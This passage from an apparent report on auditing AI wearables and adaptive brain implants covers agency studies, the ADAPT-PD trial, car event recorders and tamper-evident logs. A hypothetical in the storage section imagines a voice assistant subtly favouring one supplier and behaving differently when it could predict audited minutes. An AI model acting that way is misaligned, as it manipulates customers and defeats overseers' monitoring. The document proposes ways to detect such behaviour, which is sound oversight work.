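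After the first experiment, eight participants made comments suggesting that they had felt in control of taps the machine had triggered. One said that they had not noticed the machine moving their finger on the taps they had rated 7. If such a tap had started equipment that injured someone, this person might honestly have accepted the blame. A few of the participants who felt only tingling made the opposite mistake and doubted that they had caused movements they had made themselves.

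The participants in these experiments all intended to tap and had no other option. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, asked twelve people to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did, but delivered a pulse timed by Kasahara and colleagues' method in both cases. On red trials the pulse nearly always made them tap, and they rated their control 1.5 out of 7 on average. On green trials the average was 3.5, and six participants said they were confused about who had started the movement.

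A wearer's report is therefore quite good evidence that a machine forced an unwanted movement, but much weaker evidence about a movement the wearer was already planning to make. The result of the movement can also influence the report. In *Whose touch is this?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2021), people chose between two answers by tapping with either hand while stimulation made them tap the correct or incorrect answer. When the stimulation matched the person's choice, a good outcome biased their judgement of who had acted. Otherwise, their judgement depended on whether they or the machine had been faster.

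Although the Chicago system isn't designed to hide its pulses among the wearer's own movements, four participants saw a purpose in movements that the researchers had planted as errors. One decided that the pointless elbow movements with the camera were "trying to let me look through this window", meaning the viewfinder. An investigator who heard that explanation could easily conclude that the system was working correctly.

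A sensor on the muscle offers better evidence. Tanaka and colleagues built a device that detects a muscle's electrical activity just before it moves, and stimulates the muscle only then. It made simple reactions about 23 milliseconds faster. In the trials with red and green lights, participants responded correctly 89.2% of the time and rated their control on red trials 6.1 on average. The device's recordings could also show whether the wearer's muscle became active before the pulse, although the software would have to separate the muscle's signal from the much stronger stimulation.

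*体の動き出しは機械が、動く方向は人が決めるインターフェースを開発* (2026), from the Japanese research institute AIST, describes a system that starts an arm movement by stimulating the shoulder, while the person chooses the direction. In a test with 12 people, movements began 63 milliseconds earlier than without stimulation, and 1.4% went in the wrong direction. After an accident with such a device, an investigator would have to ask separately what determined the movement's timing and what determined its direction.

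### "Only when invited"

The designers answer worries about control by saying that the AI acts only when the wearer invites it and that the wearer can interrupt it at any time, as the University of Chicago put it after the paper won an award. Ho and colleagues argue that this preserves autonomy even though the movements are involuntary. *FlexGuard* (2025), a set of design guidelines for wearable devices in strength training, supports part of their case. It accepts that physical assistance can preserve a person's agency if the person starts the action, understands the system's influence and can stop it.

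This is a strong reply to the fear of a device that seizes someone's arm without warning. Some devices can't offer it, since a brain implant that adjusts itself continuously could hardly ask before every change. But asking for help with a window doesn't mean agreeing to each movement, and a spoken summary such as "I will move fingers and arm" leaves out the direction, force and order. The Chicago system can also preview a plan with a weak current that the wearer feels as a nudge or a tingle, which may be more informative. The study tested neither kind of preview.

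Wearers can interrupt a movement only if they notice a problem in time. Tanaka and colleagues' participants could rarely resist a brief pulse, even when they knew they should keep still. The Chicago system's slower movements leave more time, but someone who thinks a movement is their own has no reason to resist it. A developer can also easily remove the requirement that the wearer invite the movement. The MIT code includes a demonstration in which the camera detects a ball and triggers an avoidance response, which would be of little use if the wearer had to ask first.

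To measure how well the protections work, a tester could have volunteers request help with harmless objects, then signal them partway through the movement to stop it, by speaking in some trials and by resisting in others. The tester would record how far the limb travelled before the current stopped, and repeat the trials in a noisy room and with the volunteer's posture changed after the request. If the stop worked in all 300 independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for opening a window, but not for using a mitre saw.

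## Brain implants that adjust their own stimulation

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses into the brain through surgically implanted electrodes. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, which makes people slow, stiff and shaky. Wires under the skin connect the electrodes to a battery-powered stimulator. In conventional DBS, called continuous DBS, the current stays at the level chosen in the clinic unless someone changes it. In adaptive DBS, a form of closed-loop stimulation, the implant measures electrical activity in the brain and changes the current by itself.

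The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's adaptive system, BrainSense, in February 2025. Medtronic (2025) called it the world's first for Parkinson's. More than 40,000 people already had one of the company's Percept stimulators, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease*. The adaptive program was installed on these implants but switched off, so a clinic could turn it on without another operation.

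### A rule simple enough to work out by hand

Groups of brain cells near the electrodes produce a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, called beta activity. It tends to be stronger when a person with Parkinson's is stiff and slow, and weaker when medication or stimulation is working. BrainSense can track a narrow band of frequencies anywhere between 8 and 30 cycles per second.

Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe two ways of using this signal. In dual-threshold mode, a clinician sets a lower threshold L and an upper threshold U for the signal's strength P, along with a minimum and a maximum current. The implant then follows this rule:

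- If P > U, raise the current until it reaches the maximum.
- If L ≤ P ≤ U, leave the current alone.
- If P < L, lower the current until it reaches the minimum.

By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall. In the trial that led to approval, the lower and upper limits in this mode averaged 2.1 and 3.0 milliamps. If the ramp times cover that whole range, the current rises by 0.36 milliamps per minute and falls by 0.18. The run below uses these rates, with invented thresholds of 20 and 30, and ignores the implant's delay of a second or two before reacting.

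| Minutes | Signal | What the implant does | Current at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2.50 mA |
| 0 to 1 | 35 | Raises the current | 2.86 mA |
| 1 to 2 | 34 | Raises it to the maximum | 3.00 mA |
| 2 to 4 | 26 | Leaves it alone | 3.00 mA |
| 4 to 9 | 15 | Lowers it to the minimum | 2.10 mA |
| 9 to 10 | 12 | Keeps it at the minimum | 2.10 mA |

In single-threshold mode, the current moves between its limits in about a quarter of a second when the signal crosses the threshold. If the signal crosses it on only one side of the brain, the current still changes on both.

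Neither mode uses a language model, and the rule doesn't learn. An auditor who had the signal and the settings could calculate the correct current for any moment, which nobody can do for a chatbot's next sentence. The clinician makes the difficult decisions earlier, when choosing the settings. To set the dual thresholds, the clinician holds the current at its minimum for 30 seconds and then at its maximum, and records the average signal each time. The implant may then use those thresholds for months, through sleep, exercise and changes in medication.

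### Machine learning in research

Researchers are trying more complicated controllers, particularly for walking, which may need different stimulation from tremor or stiffness. In June 2026, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI brain 'pacemaker' helps Parkinson's patients walk* reported on one such effort. Stimulating Brains' *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement* describes work at the Swiss university EPFL on using brain signals to adjust stimulation to what a person is doing. The researchers made recordings in 35 people and tested this approach in another four. Some walked better with more stimulation and others with less. The tests were brief and supervised, so they don't show how well such a system would work over an ordinary day.

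Helen Bronte-Stewart's laboratory used a simpler classifier, which measures how long bursts of beta activity last. Stimulation guided by this classifier reduced freezing, in which a person's feet suddenly seem stuck to the floor, about as well as continuous stimulation, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*.

A learned classifier would make audits harder, because an investigator would have to check whether the software had correctly recognised walking as well as whether the current was right for walking. The log would need to include the classifier's version, the signals it received and its output. Some cochlear implants already have a mild form of this problem, because their sound processors automatically classify the surroundings as speech, noise or music and adjust their settings to match. A recording of the room wouldn't show which pulses reached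 the listener's hearing nerve.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence for BrainSense comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial's main group of 68 people, all already doing well on continuous stimulation. Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive settings. Participants who could use both adaptive modes then spent 30 days in each, in random order, without knowing which was which. Those who could use only one spent 30 days in it.

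The participants kept diaries, recording every half hour whether their symptoms were under control. Good time was time when they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. A mode counted as successful for a participant if it reduced their good time by less than two hours a day compared with continuous stimulation. The table uses figures from the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025).

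| Result | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 40 | 35 |
| Met the goal | 91% | 79% |
| Met the goal, counting people who had found the mode unacceptable | 79% | 64% |
| Average change in good time per day | +1.3 hours | +0.6 hours |
| Average change in time with poor control | −1.6 hours | −0.7 hours |
| Electrical energy delivered | −13% | −15% |
| Median change in battery life, per year | +5% | −4% |

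The gain in dual-threshold mode is large enough to matter to patients, since doctors consider an extra hour a day meaningful. The success rates are less impressive than they look, because a person could lose an hour and a half of good time every day and still count as a success. The main analysis also left out people who tried a mode and found it unacceptable. With them included, the lower confidence limit for single-threshold mode is 46%, below the trial's 50% target.

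The original plan allowed a larger loss, and the FDA found a statistical flaw in that plan during its review. The two-hour limit is stricter, but it can't support a formal test because it was set after the data were in.

Participants also knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so hope may have made their diary entries more favorable. Average quality-of-life scores hardly changed. Each participant wore a movement-tracking watch, but its readings did not correlate with the standard measures. The FDA suggests that the watch may not have been sensitive enough, or may have missed symptoms in the feet and the other hand. Medtronic acknowledges in *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* that 34% of the main group dropped out before the evaluation, and that it cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is better.

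The same document reports that 98% of participants preferred the adaptive system. That figure comes from the 44 out of 45 who chose to stay on it for the next phase, and anyone who wanted continuous stimulation had to leave the trial. When asked directly in a questionnaire, 70% preferred dual-threshold mode to their old treatment and 67% preferred single-threshold mode.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, estimates that 45% to 65% of patients did better on adaptive stimulation, depending on the mode, and finds no reliable way to predict which patients will. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a smaller study using the commercial system, reports a similar result. Six of its eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, though only three clearly improved in both well-being and movement.

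The FDA's safety figures cover 85 people, because they include a second group whose electrodes could steer the current. Clinicians recorded 75 stimulation-related problems while adjusting the settings, mostly involuntary movements or worse Parkinson's symptoms, and 23 more during the evaluation. Reprogramming dealt with nearly all of them. Over the whole trial, 34 people had at least one fall. People with Parkinson's often fall, and nobody stayed on continuous stimulation for comparison, so the trial can't show how many falls the adaptive system caused or prevented. One person had a fall and a spinal fracture during an optional extension of the trial, and both counted as serious device-related events.

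### One number for ten minutes

An investigator looking into one of those falls would want to know the current when the patient fell, but at home BrainSense stores ten-minute averages of the current and the brain signal. The older Percept PC stimulator keeps these averages for 60 days and the rechargeable Percept RC for 35 before new data overwrite them, according to Swinnen, Buijink and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and practical suggestions for using local field potential recordings*. A patient who visits the clinic every six months arrives with a record of the last two months at most.

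At 130 pulses per second, a common setting for DBS, one stored value stands for

130 × 60 × 10 = 78,000 pulses.

Swinnen and colleagues point out that newer electrodes can't measure the brain signal during stimulation at 130 pulses per second, so clinicians often use 125 instead. The implant samples the signal 250 times per second and stores one value for every ten minutes, so each value summarises 150,000 samples and covers 75,000 pulses at the 125 setting.

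During the ten-minute run in the earlier table, the current went up to its maximum and down to its minimum. This is hidden by the averages, which were 2.65 milliamps for the current and 20.8 for the signal. Since 20.8 lies between the two thresholds, a reviewer would reasonably conclude that the implant had left the current alone. Stanslaski and colleagues describe another chart, which gives the share of each day that the signal spent above, between and below the thresholds. It would hint that the current had moved, but not when.

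A record of average current can hide more in single-threshold mode. A current that spends half its time at 2 milliamps and half at 3 has the same average as a steady 2.5. But electrical energy depends on the square of the current, and the average of 4 and 9 is 6.5, compared with 6.25 for the steady current. The two records would match even though one brain had received 4% more energy in hundreds of short bursts. The record also couldn't help determine whether a patient would feel any difference.

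Patients can mark an event, such as a bout of tremor, with a handheld controller. The implant then captures 30 seconds of brain activity, keeps a summary of the frequencies and discards the raw signal. It doesn't store the stimulation current at that moment, so a clinician has to estimate it from the ten-minute averages. The implant's clock can also drift by several minutes over weeks or months.

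Clinicians read the record on a tablet, where it can also mislead them. One extreme reading, perhaps from a sudden movement, can stretch the graph's scale so far that the brain signal looks like zero for the whole period. The true pattern is still in the data, but someone has to export the file and redraw the graph to see it. Outsiders can do this if they have the file. *At-Home Data*, for example, is a guide to software that reads the recordings. But the export goes through the clinic's equipment, so a patient who wants an independent opinion will normally need the clinic's help.

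A fuller record could include the current and signal on each side of the brain once per second. At two bytes per value, this would take about 0.7 megabytes a day. That is trivial for a phone but less so for an implant, where memory is limited and recording drains the battery. In dual-threshold mode, the implant could instead record the time whenever the current starts to increase, starts to decrease or stops changing. Anyone with the ramp rates could then reconstruct the current almost exactly. For cases where a patient falls, it would help if marking an event protected the last hour of the record from being overwritten.

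### When low current looks correct

In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient called Benjamin describes several weeks when the implant kept dropping to its lowest permitted current. That level suited sleep but was too low for an active day. Benjamin moved more slowly, slurred words, froze more often and had a few falls. The implant reportedly failed to detect a strong enough beta signal, so it lowered the current as if less were needed.

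This is one patient's account, without the device's data, and Benjamin had previously been a strong supporter of the technology. If the explanation is right, the implant followed its rule. The record would show a weak signal and a low current, just as it would during a good night's sleep or when medication was working well. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs to know what the person was doing and how well they could move.

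The minimum current is the main protection against this failure. In early experiments, the current could fall to zero and symptoms sometimes returned. ADAPT-PD therefore set each person's minimum at a level that still gave acceptable relief. But clinicians judge that level during a visit, and Benjamin's experience suggests a setting can become inadequate later.

Benjamin could not change the limits and needed an appointment for even a small adjustment. Patients can pause the adaptive mode, which returns the implant to a fixed current chosen by the clinician, and Benjamin eventually went back to continuous stimulation. The pause is a good safeguard if the patient realises the implant is the problem. Benjamin knew a great deal about the device and still had weeks of trouble. A patient who knew less might blame the disease, a late tablet or a bad night.

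Benjamin would like future implants to use data from wearable sensors. This makes sense because a sensor on the body can detect shuffling that a brain signal misses. But the watch in ADAPT-PD is a warning that the sensor has to be good enough, and a controller that relies on it would have one more component that could fail.

### Changes in mood and judgement

A patient who becomes slow and stiff will probably notice, even if the cause is unclear. Changes in mood are harder to notice because they can affect the patient's judgement. The FDA lists the same possible effects for continuous and adaptive stimulation, including depression, suicidal thoughts, apathy, irritability, disinhibition and hypomania. Someone with hypomania, a state of unusual energy and elation, may feel better than they have for years and see no reason to call the clinic.

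Such effects were rare in ADAPT-PD. The stimulation-related events included one case each of apathy, depressed mood and slowed thinking. One person also had an impulse-control disorder, but it began before the adaptive stimulation did. Nobody reported suicidal thoughts. But the trial excluded people with high depression scores, and it was small. Even if none of 60 people develops hypomania, the true rate could be almost 5%, at 95% confidence.

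In 2004, long before adaptive systems reached clinics, Albert Leentjens and colleagues published a Dutch case of a 62-year-old man whose stimulation allowed him to move but made him manic. He ran up large debts, and drugs for the mania did not help. When his doctors changed the settings, his judgement returned, but he was bedridden. While clear-headed, he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on rather than in a nursing home without it. His doctors could ask him while he was competent because they could adjust the current first. An implant that raised the current again by itself could change a person's judgement between one conversation and the next.

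Patients differ on whether such changes feel like their own. In interviews that Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published in 2006, some people with Parkinson's no longer felt like themselves after surgery, and one described feeling like an electric doll. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues later interviewed people who had received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt that the treatment had given them back their real selves. Neither group is simply mistaken, because a person who has been ill for fifteen years may have no obvious "normal" self to compare with, and relatives may prefer the person to be quieter.

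Researchers also disagree about how often DBS changes someone's personality. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles, found that ethicists discussed such changes far more often than anyone had measured them, and warned that the debate had become a bubble. They fairly criticized claims that personality change is common, but a shortage of studies doesn't show that it is rare. Even a carefully documented change may not come from the stimulation, because doctors often reduce Parkinson's drugs after surgery, and both the drugs and their withdrawal can affect mood and impulsivity.

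For oversight, noticing a change in the patient matters more at first than finding its cause. People can mistake a movement that a machine triggered in their muscles for their own, and a change of mood offers even fewer clues about its origin. A partner or close friend who fills in a short questionnaire every month would be a useful second monitor. The patient should choose that person and agree in advance on what they may report, because a relative who dislikes a new hobby or friend could otherwise report it as a side effect.

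### What the FDA examined

The FDA's summary lists no new laboratory bench studies or animal studies for the adaptive feature. The electrodes, stimulator and pulses had not changed, so earlier tests of them still applied. Medtronic tested the new software, checked that the whole system still worked with existing implants, and examined whether electromagnetic interference could disturb the measurement of brain signals. The clinical evidence came from ADAPT-PD.

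The review identified a problem for people who have two stimulators. One might detect the other's pulses, misclassify them as brain activity and change the current in response. Under the instructions, clinicians should therefore not use the adaptive mode in these patients. The fault would not show up in a log of commands, since each device would be following its own rule.

For cybersecurity, the summary cites FDA guidance from 2005 on networked devices that contain off-the-shelf software. Since 2023, US law has also required companies applying to sell connected medical devices to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide security updates and list their software components. Newer FDA guidance recommends that devices detect and log security events. Such a log could show who connected to an implant and what they changed, but not how much current the implant delivered afterwards. A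 device could therefore meet the security recommendations even if the only record of that current after a patient fell was a ten-minute average.

Unauthorised access is a realistic concern. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues at the Belgian university KU Leuven examined a widely used brain stimulator and found that its wireless link was poorly protected. Their findings may not apply to newer devices. As a defence, they proposed that the implant use the patient's own brain signals to create encryption keys. Access can't be restricted too tightly, however, because an emergency doctor may need to turn off the stimulation in an unconscious patient.

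### Red-teaming without endangering patients

Nobody should test a brain implant for dangerous behaviour by trying to make a patient manic or by breaking into one that someone is using, and most of the useful tests don't require either.

Testers could check a stimulator on a bench by putting its electrodes in salt water, which conducts electricity somewhat as tissue does, and feeding in brain signals that patients have agreed to share. They would measure every pulse and check whether the current follows the rule. They could then add the electrical traces of a heartbeat or a sudden movement, weaken the signal until it disappears, or change the clock. Benjamin's problem would be a good first test. Surgeons remove old stimulators when the batteries run down, and patients could donate them for this work and for security research in a shielded room. Security researchers should report any weakness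 privately to the manufacturer and the FDA before publishing it, so that patients can be protected first.

Unlike a salt-water tank, a brain responds to stimulation. To imitate that response, testers could connect the controller to a computer model in which more current weakens the beta signal, then run it through thousands of simulated days with missed tablets and poor sleep. This could reveal settings that make the current swing back and forth or stay at the minimum, but it could not establish how a real person would feel. Animal experiments would be justified only for questions about living tissue that neither the tank nor the model could answer.

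Tests with volunteers would stay within a range of currents that the clinician has chosen beforehand and the patient already tolerates. Patients and assessors shouldn't know which mode is running. HMP Global Learning Network's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Shows Promise in Enhancing Parkinson Disease Treatment* reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, ran a blinded, randomised pilot of adaptive stimulation, so such blinding is feasible. As in a fixed-wording test, the comparison could keep one thing constant, such as the average current, and vary only its timing. Volunteers would need an easy way to return to their usual settings, and someone who knows them well should also be able to ask for a pause. Volunteers should agree to this person's role while on their usual settings, before the experiment could affect their judgement.

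## The recorder that automated cars must carry, as a model for wearables

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a recorder, and its rules for that recorder are a useful starting point for designing a log for smart glasses, wristbands or muscle stimulators. These cars steer, accelerate and brake themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, but the driver must stay available to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

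### Ten seconds to take over

In the regulation, a transition demand is the signal for the driver to take over. The car must issue one before it reaches an expected limit, such as a motorway exit, and as soon as it detects an unexpected limit, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. It must also issue one when there is a failure, or when the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second.

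The car must also monitor whether the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a separate warning, and it must issue a transition demand if that warning lasts 15 seconds.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | What the recorder must store |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a haptic cue or both; suspends other activities on its displays | The demand and its reason |
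| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include a haptic cue if the car is moving | Nothing |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop by itself and makes the signal more urgent, for example with red flashing | The start of this manoeuvre |
| When the driver takes over | Switches the system off | The time and the driver's action |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 144 metres in the first 4 seconds and 361 metres in 10. The automatic stop normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so from that speed it needs at least another 163 metres. The car may slow down earlier, and after a severe failure it may begin the stop immediately.

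### What the recorder stores

The recorder also logs emergency manoeuvres, collisions, severe failures, and any time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date and the time. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

The regulation sets no minimum capacity for the recorder, but manufacturers must document how much theirs holds. New entries may overwrite only the oldest ones. A footnote mentions a proposal for 2,500 timestamps, which corresponds to six months of use at about 14 a day. In passenger cars, the data must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests, and investigators must be able to retrieve it without the car's main power supply.

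Anyone with legal access can read the entries through the car's standard diagnostic port. National and regional law determines who has that access, so whether drivers can get the record depends on where they live. The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but doesn't prescribe a method.

Perhaps the best rule for wearables to copy is that the driver can't switch the system on unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car must normally issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take back control.

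The recorder is mainly meant to monitor safety and identify when the system was driving, though its data may also help settle liability, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The page also describes a later amendment that replaced "aborted lane change procedure" with "aborted lane change manoeuvre" in the list of events.

A broader regulation, No. 185, would require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data for oversight, according to a June report by UN News (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object, so the regulation is not yet in force. An April correction to the draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. These images would preserve some of the surrounding context that the current recorder lacks.

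### What an entry leaves out

After a failed takeover, the current recorder might hold "transition demand, unplanned event, 12:00:00". This entry doesn't show which light, sound or haptic cue the car used, how strong any vibration was, or whether the driver felt it. The recorder also doesn't have to make a separate entry when the car changes to a stronger warning.

In a car, an investigator can recover some of this. Engineers design the warnings in advance, so the investigator should be able to tell from the software version which signals the car was meant to give. Approval testers also assess the warnings before the car goes on sale. The regulation requires loud, clear sounds and visual signals of adequate size and contrast, but it sets no standard for the strength of vibrations. If the car detects that a broken vibration motor prevents it from giving the required warning, it must issue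 a transition demand, and the recorder logs a system failure. The recorder makes no entry for an undetected fault, or for a thick coat that keeps the driver from feeling the seat vibrate.

Each recorded time may also be off by up to a second. Suppose the recorder logs a demand at 12:00:00 and the driver's steering at 12:00:03. If the two errors are independent, the real gap could be from 1 to 5 seconds, so the investigator can't tell whether the deadline for the stronger warning had passed when the driver reacted.

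The list of events the recorder must log also omits the separate warning about the driver's availability. A drowsy driver could trigger this warning twenty times in an hour and respond each time without adding a mandatory entry.

### What records settled after a fatal crash

A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows how much the timing of warnings matters. A Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, and the driver died. A week later, Tesla said that the car had given the driver several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, and that it had not detected the driver's hands in the six seconds before the crash.

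In June, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report that gave the times of the warnings. During the car's final stretch on Autopilot, which lasted almost 19 minutes, it had issued two visual alerts and one audible alert to hold the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. It had also detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. Tesla's account was consistent with these facts, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the driver ignored warnings just before the impact.

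The records showed clearly when the car had warned the driver. They were less conclusive about what the driver's hands were doing, because the car measured turning force on the steering wheel, and a driver can rest a hand there without producing much.

Investigators also need to be able to read the records. When the same board investigated a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, it had to rely on Tesla to decode the car's data because no commercial tool could. A standard port and data format reduce this dependence on the manufacturer. Guidance for the new regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, requires a publicly available standard for retrieving the data. It also requires the vehicle's own display to show when the system was switched on and off.

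### A log for AI wearables

A wearable needs a fuller log than a car because a generative model can produce a sentence, picture or movement that nobody designed in advance, so knowing the software version reveals much less about the output. A suitable log would contain the model's decision, the command sent to the device, a measurement of what the device produced, the surrounding context, and the software and calibration versions.

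The following invented example concerns a pedestrian who misses a turning while wearing camera glasses and a vibrating wristband.

| Record | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 0 ms: picture of the junction, direction of walking | The model had a clear view of the turning |
| Decision | 640 ms: "turn left" | The model chose correctly |
| Command | 660 ms: three pulses at full strength | The software translated the decision correctly |
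| Measured output | 700 ms: vibration at 40% of the expected strength | The motor, battery or strap is at fault |
| Versions | Model, wristband software, last calibration | A tester can recreate the setup |

With only the decision and the command, the investigator would probably conclude that the pedestrian had ignored a clear cue. The measurement gives the investigator reason to examine the wristband instead.

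The measurement has to suit the channel. A microphone near an earpiece can record its sound, and a circuit can measure the current that reaches an electrode. For an overlay, the device can save the final image, although the wearer may see something different. No sensor in the device can establish what the wearer felt or noticed. As a partial substitute, a wearable could log that the wearer turned, said "stop" or took the device off, just as the car's recorder logs whether the driver steered, braked or pressed a button.

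All the entries need one clock, and an accuracy of one second is too poor for many wearables. In Kasahara and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 80 milliseconds strongly affected whether people felt that they or the machine had moved their finger. The problem is harder when the glasses, a phone and a cloud server each have a clock. Suppose the phone sends a message at time t₀, the server replies with its own time s, and the reply arrives at t₁. The phone can estimate the difference between the clocks as

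s − (t₀ + t₁)/2,

with an error of at most (t₁ − t₀)/2. If the exchange takes 80 milliseconds, the estimate is within 40 milliseconds. That is good enough for investigating a late answer about a crossing. A muscle stimulator should time its pulses and the wearer's muscle signals on the device itself.

Some products don't need the full log. A car's recorder stores little data, so it intrudes little on privacy, but a full log from smart glasses would record much of the wearer's life and the lives of people nearby. A calming wristband could reasonably keep only its commands, measurements and settings. A device that moves someone's arm near a saw should keep everything in the table.

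### Recording and replaying

*From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, August 2026), a survey of smart glasses, takes a compatible approach. It treats what the glasses capture as streams aligned in time, including pictures, sound, movement, gaze, the user's actions, and the device's state and permissions. It also ties any claim about what smart glasses can do to a particular system version and operating environment, so a good result with last year's model doesn't automatically apply to this year's.

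In slightly simplified form, their description of the whole system is

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B).

Here o stands for the captured streams, s for the system's current memory and context, and q for what the user wants. B covers practical limits such as battery power and network availability. The system F produces feedback y, an updated memory s′ and possibly an action α, such as a reminder or a purchase.

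The formula shows what a tester needs to replay an event. The pictures and the model version aren't enough, because the answer may also depend on data the glasses stored last week or on a network fault. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider has to keep the old version available. Zhang and colleagues list changes in models and services among the problems that research on wearable AI often omits. If the model generates its words partly at random, the tester would also need the same random numbers to reproduce the answer.

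They propose a sequence of evidence that includes replaying device streams, deliberately introducing faults, testing complete systems, observing long-term use and auditing privacy or security. Introducing faults would suit the wristband well. A tester could replay the picture of the junction while reducing the battery's power, and check whether the system detects the weak vibration.

Replaying the streams can show why the model chose "turn left", or whether a newer model would have chosen better. But replay recalculates y, the intended feedback, and the formula has no separate term for what the loudspeaker, display or motor delivered, so that has to be measured. The survey stresses that feedback can arrive too late to be useful, which is a good reason to log the time of delivery as well as the time of the decision.

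### An hour of storage

The amount of data varies enormously with what the log keeps.

| Content | Calculation | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Text of continuous speech | 150 words a minute, 6 bytes a word | 54 kB |
| Uncompressed mono audio | 24,000 samples a second, 2 bytes a sample | 173 MB |
| Raw and augmented video | Two streams at 5 Mbit/s | 4.5 GB |

The audio takes up 3,200 times as much space as the text, and the two videos take up about 83,000 times as much. A car's 2,500 entries at 20 bytes each would take up 50 kB, so six months of the car's log could be smaller than an hour of transcribed speech.

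Limited storage is therefore a weak excuse for keeping only a transcript of an assistant's voice. Glasses with 32 gigabytes of storage could hold about 185 hours of uncompressed audio, and compression at 64 kilobits per second would reduce an hour to 29 megabytes. Video is much harder to store and would fill the same space in seven hours. Uploading both streams continuously would require 10 megabits per second and drain the battery.

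A manufacturer could halve the stored video by saving only the raw view and the instructions for drawing each overlay. Software could then recreate the augmented view. The recreation would show what the glasses should have displayed, so it wouldn't reveal a frozen or delayed display unless the device also logged when each image appeared.

### Influence that triggers no recording

Car recorders avoid storing everything by saving data only when an event triggers them. A crash recorder of the kind covered by *UN Regulation No 160* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) works like the rolling buffer suggested for camera glasses and saves its recent data after a crash. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE, also recommends recording events that pass a set threshold, because the automated system "could be the only witness"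 of a collision.

Besides a jolt or a spoken command, a wearable's triggers could include an alarm from a monitor or a mismatch between a command and the measured output. Saving both video streams for 7 seconds on either side of a trigger takes 17.5 megabytes, so ten events a day would need only 175 megabytes.

Slow, repeated influence is much harder to catch. Suppose a shopping assistant always reads one supplier's name slightly more warmly than the others. No single reply is alarming, nobody falls, and the customer doesn't complain, so the event log is still empty after a year, even though the assistant may have shifted thousands of purchases. Benjamin's weeks on too little brain stimulation were similarly hard to catch because no single moment stood out.

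A running total can detect some gradual effects. Let xₖ be a score for how strongly the delivery of reply k favours the supplier, with an average of 0 for a neutral voice. The device starts with S₀ = 0 and calculates

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + xₖ − 0.1).

Subtracting 0.1 makes it harder for small random differences to add up. If the assistant scores 0.3 each time, no single reply reaches a trigger set at 3. But the running total rises by 0.2 per reply and reaches 5 after 25 replies, so a trigger set at 5 would catch the pattern within a few weeks of daily use. This works only if the designer has thought to score warmth towards suppliers.

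Random samples don't require that foresight. With the user's consent, a device could save one randomly chosen minute of audio per hour, about 3 megabytes. If the influence occurs in 5% of minutes, 60 independent samples have a 95% chance of including it. One warm sentence would prove little, so an auditor would need to compare samples from many users and then run a fixed-wording test. Neither the model nor the company should be able to predict which minutes the device will save, or the assistant could behave differently during them.

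### Altered logs and missing entries

A log is weak evidence in a dispute if its owner can edit it without being detected. In a hash chain, the device calculates a cryptographic hash of each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash, anyone with the log can recalculate the chain and compare the result with that copy to check whether anyone has altered the entries up to that point.

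Without the outside copy, a company that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. The wearer's phone could send a hash to an independent service every hour without revealing any words or pictures. If the chain holds only a picture's hash, the wearer can delete the picture and the rest of the chain will still pass the check.

A valid chain proves that nobody altered the log, but the log may still be incomplete. If the voice assistant in the Buyverse case had chained its transcripts, the hashes would have protected a record that lacked half the reply. A device that never logs its failed vibrations can also produce a valid chain.

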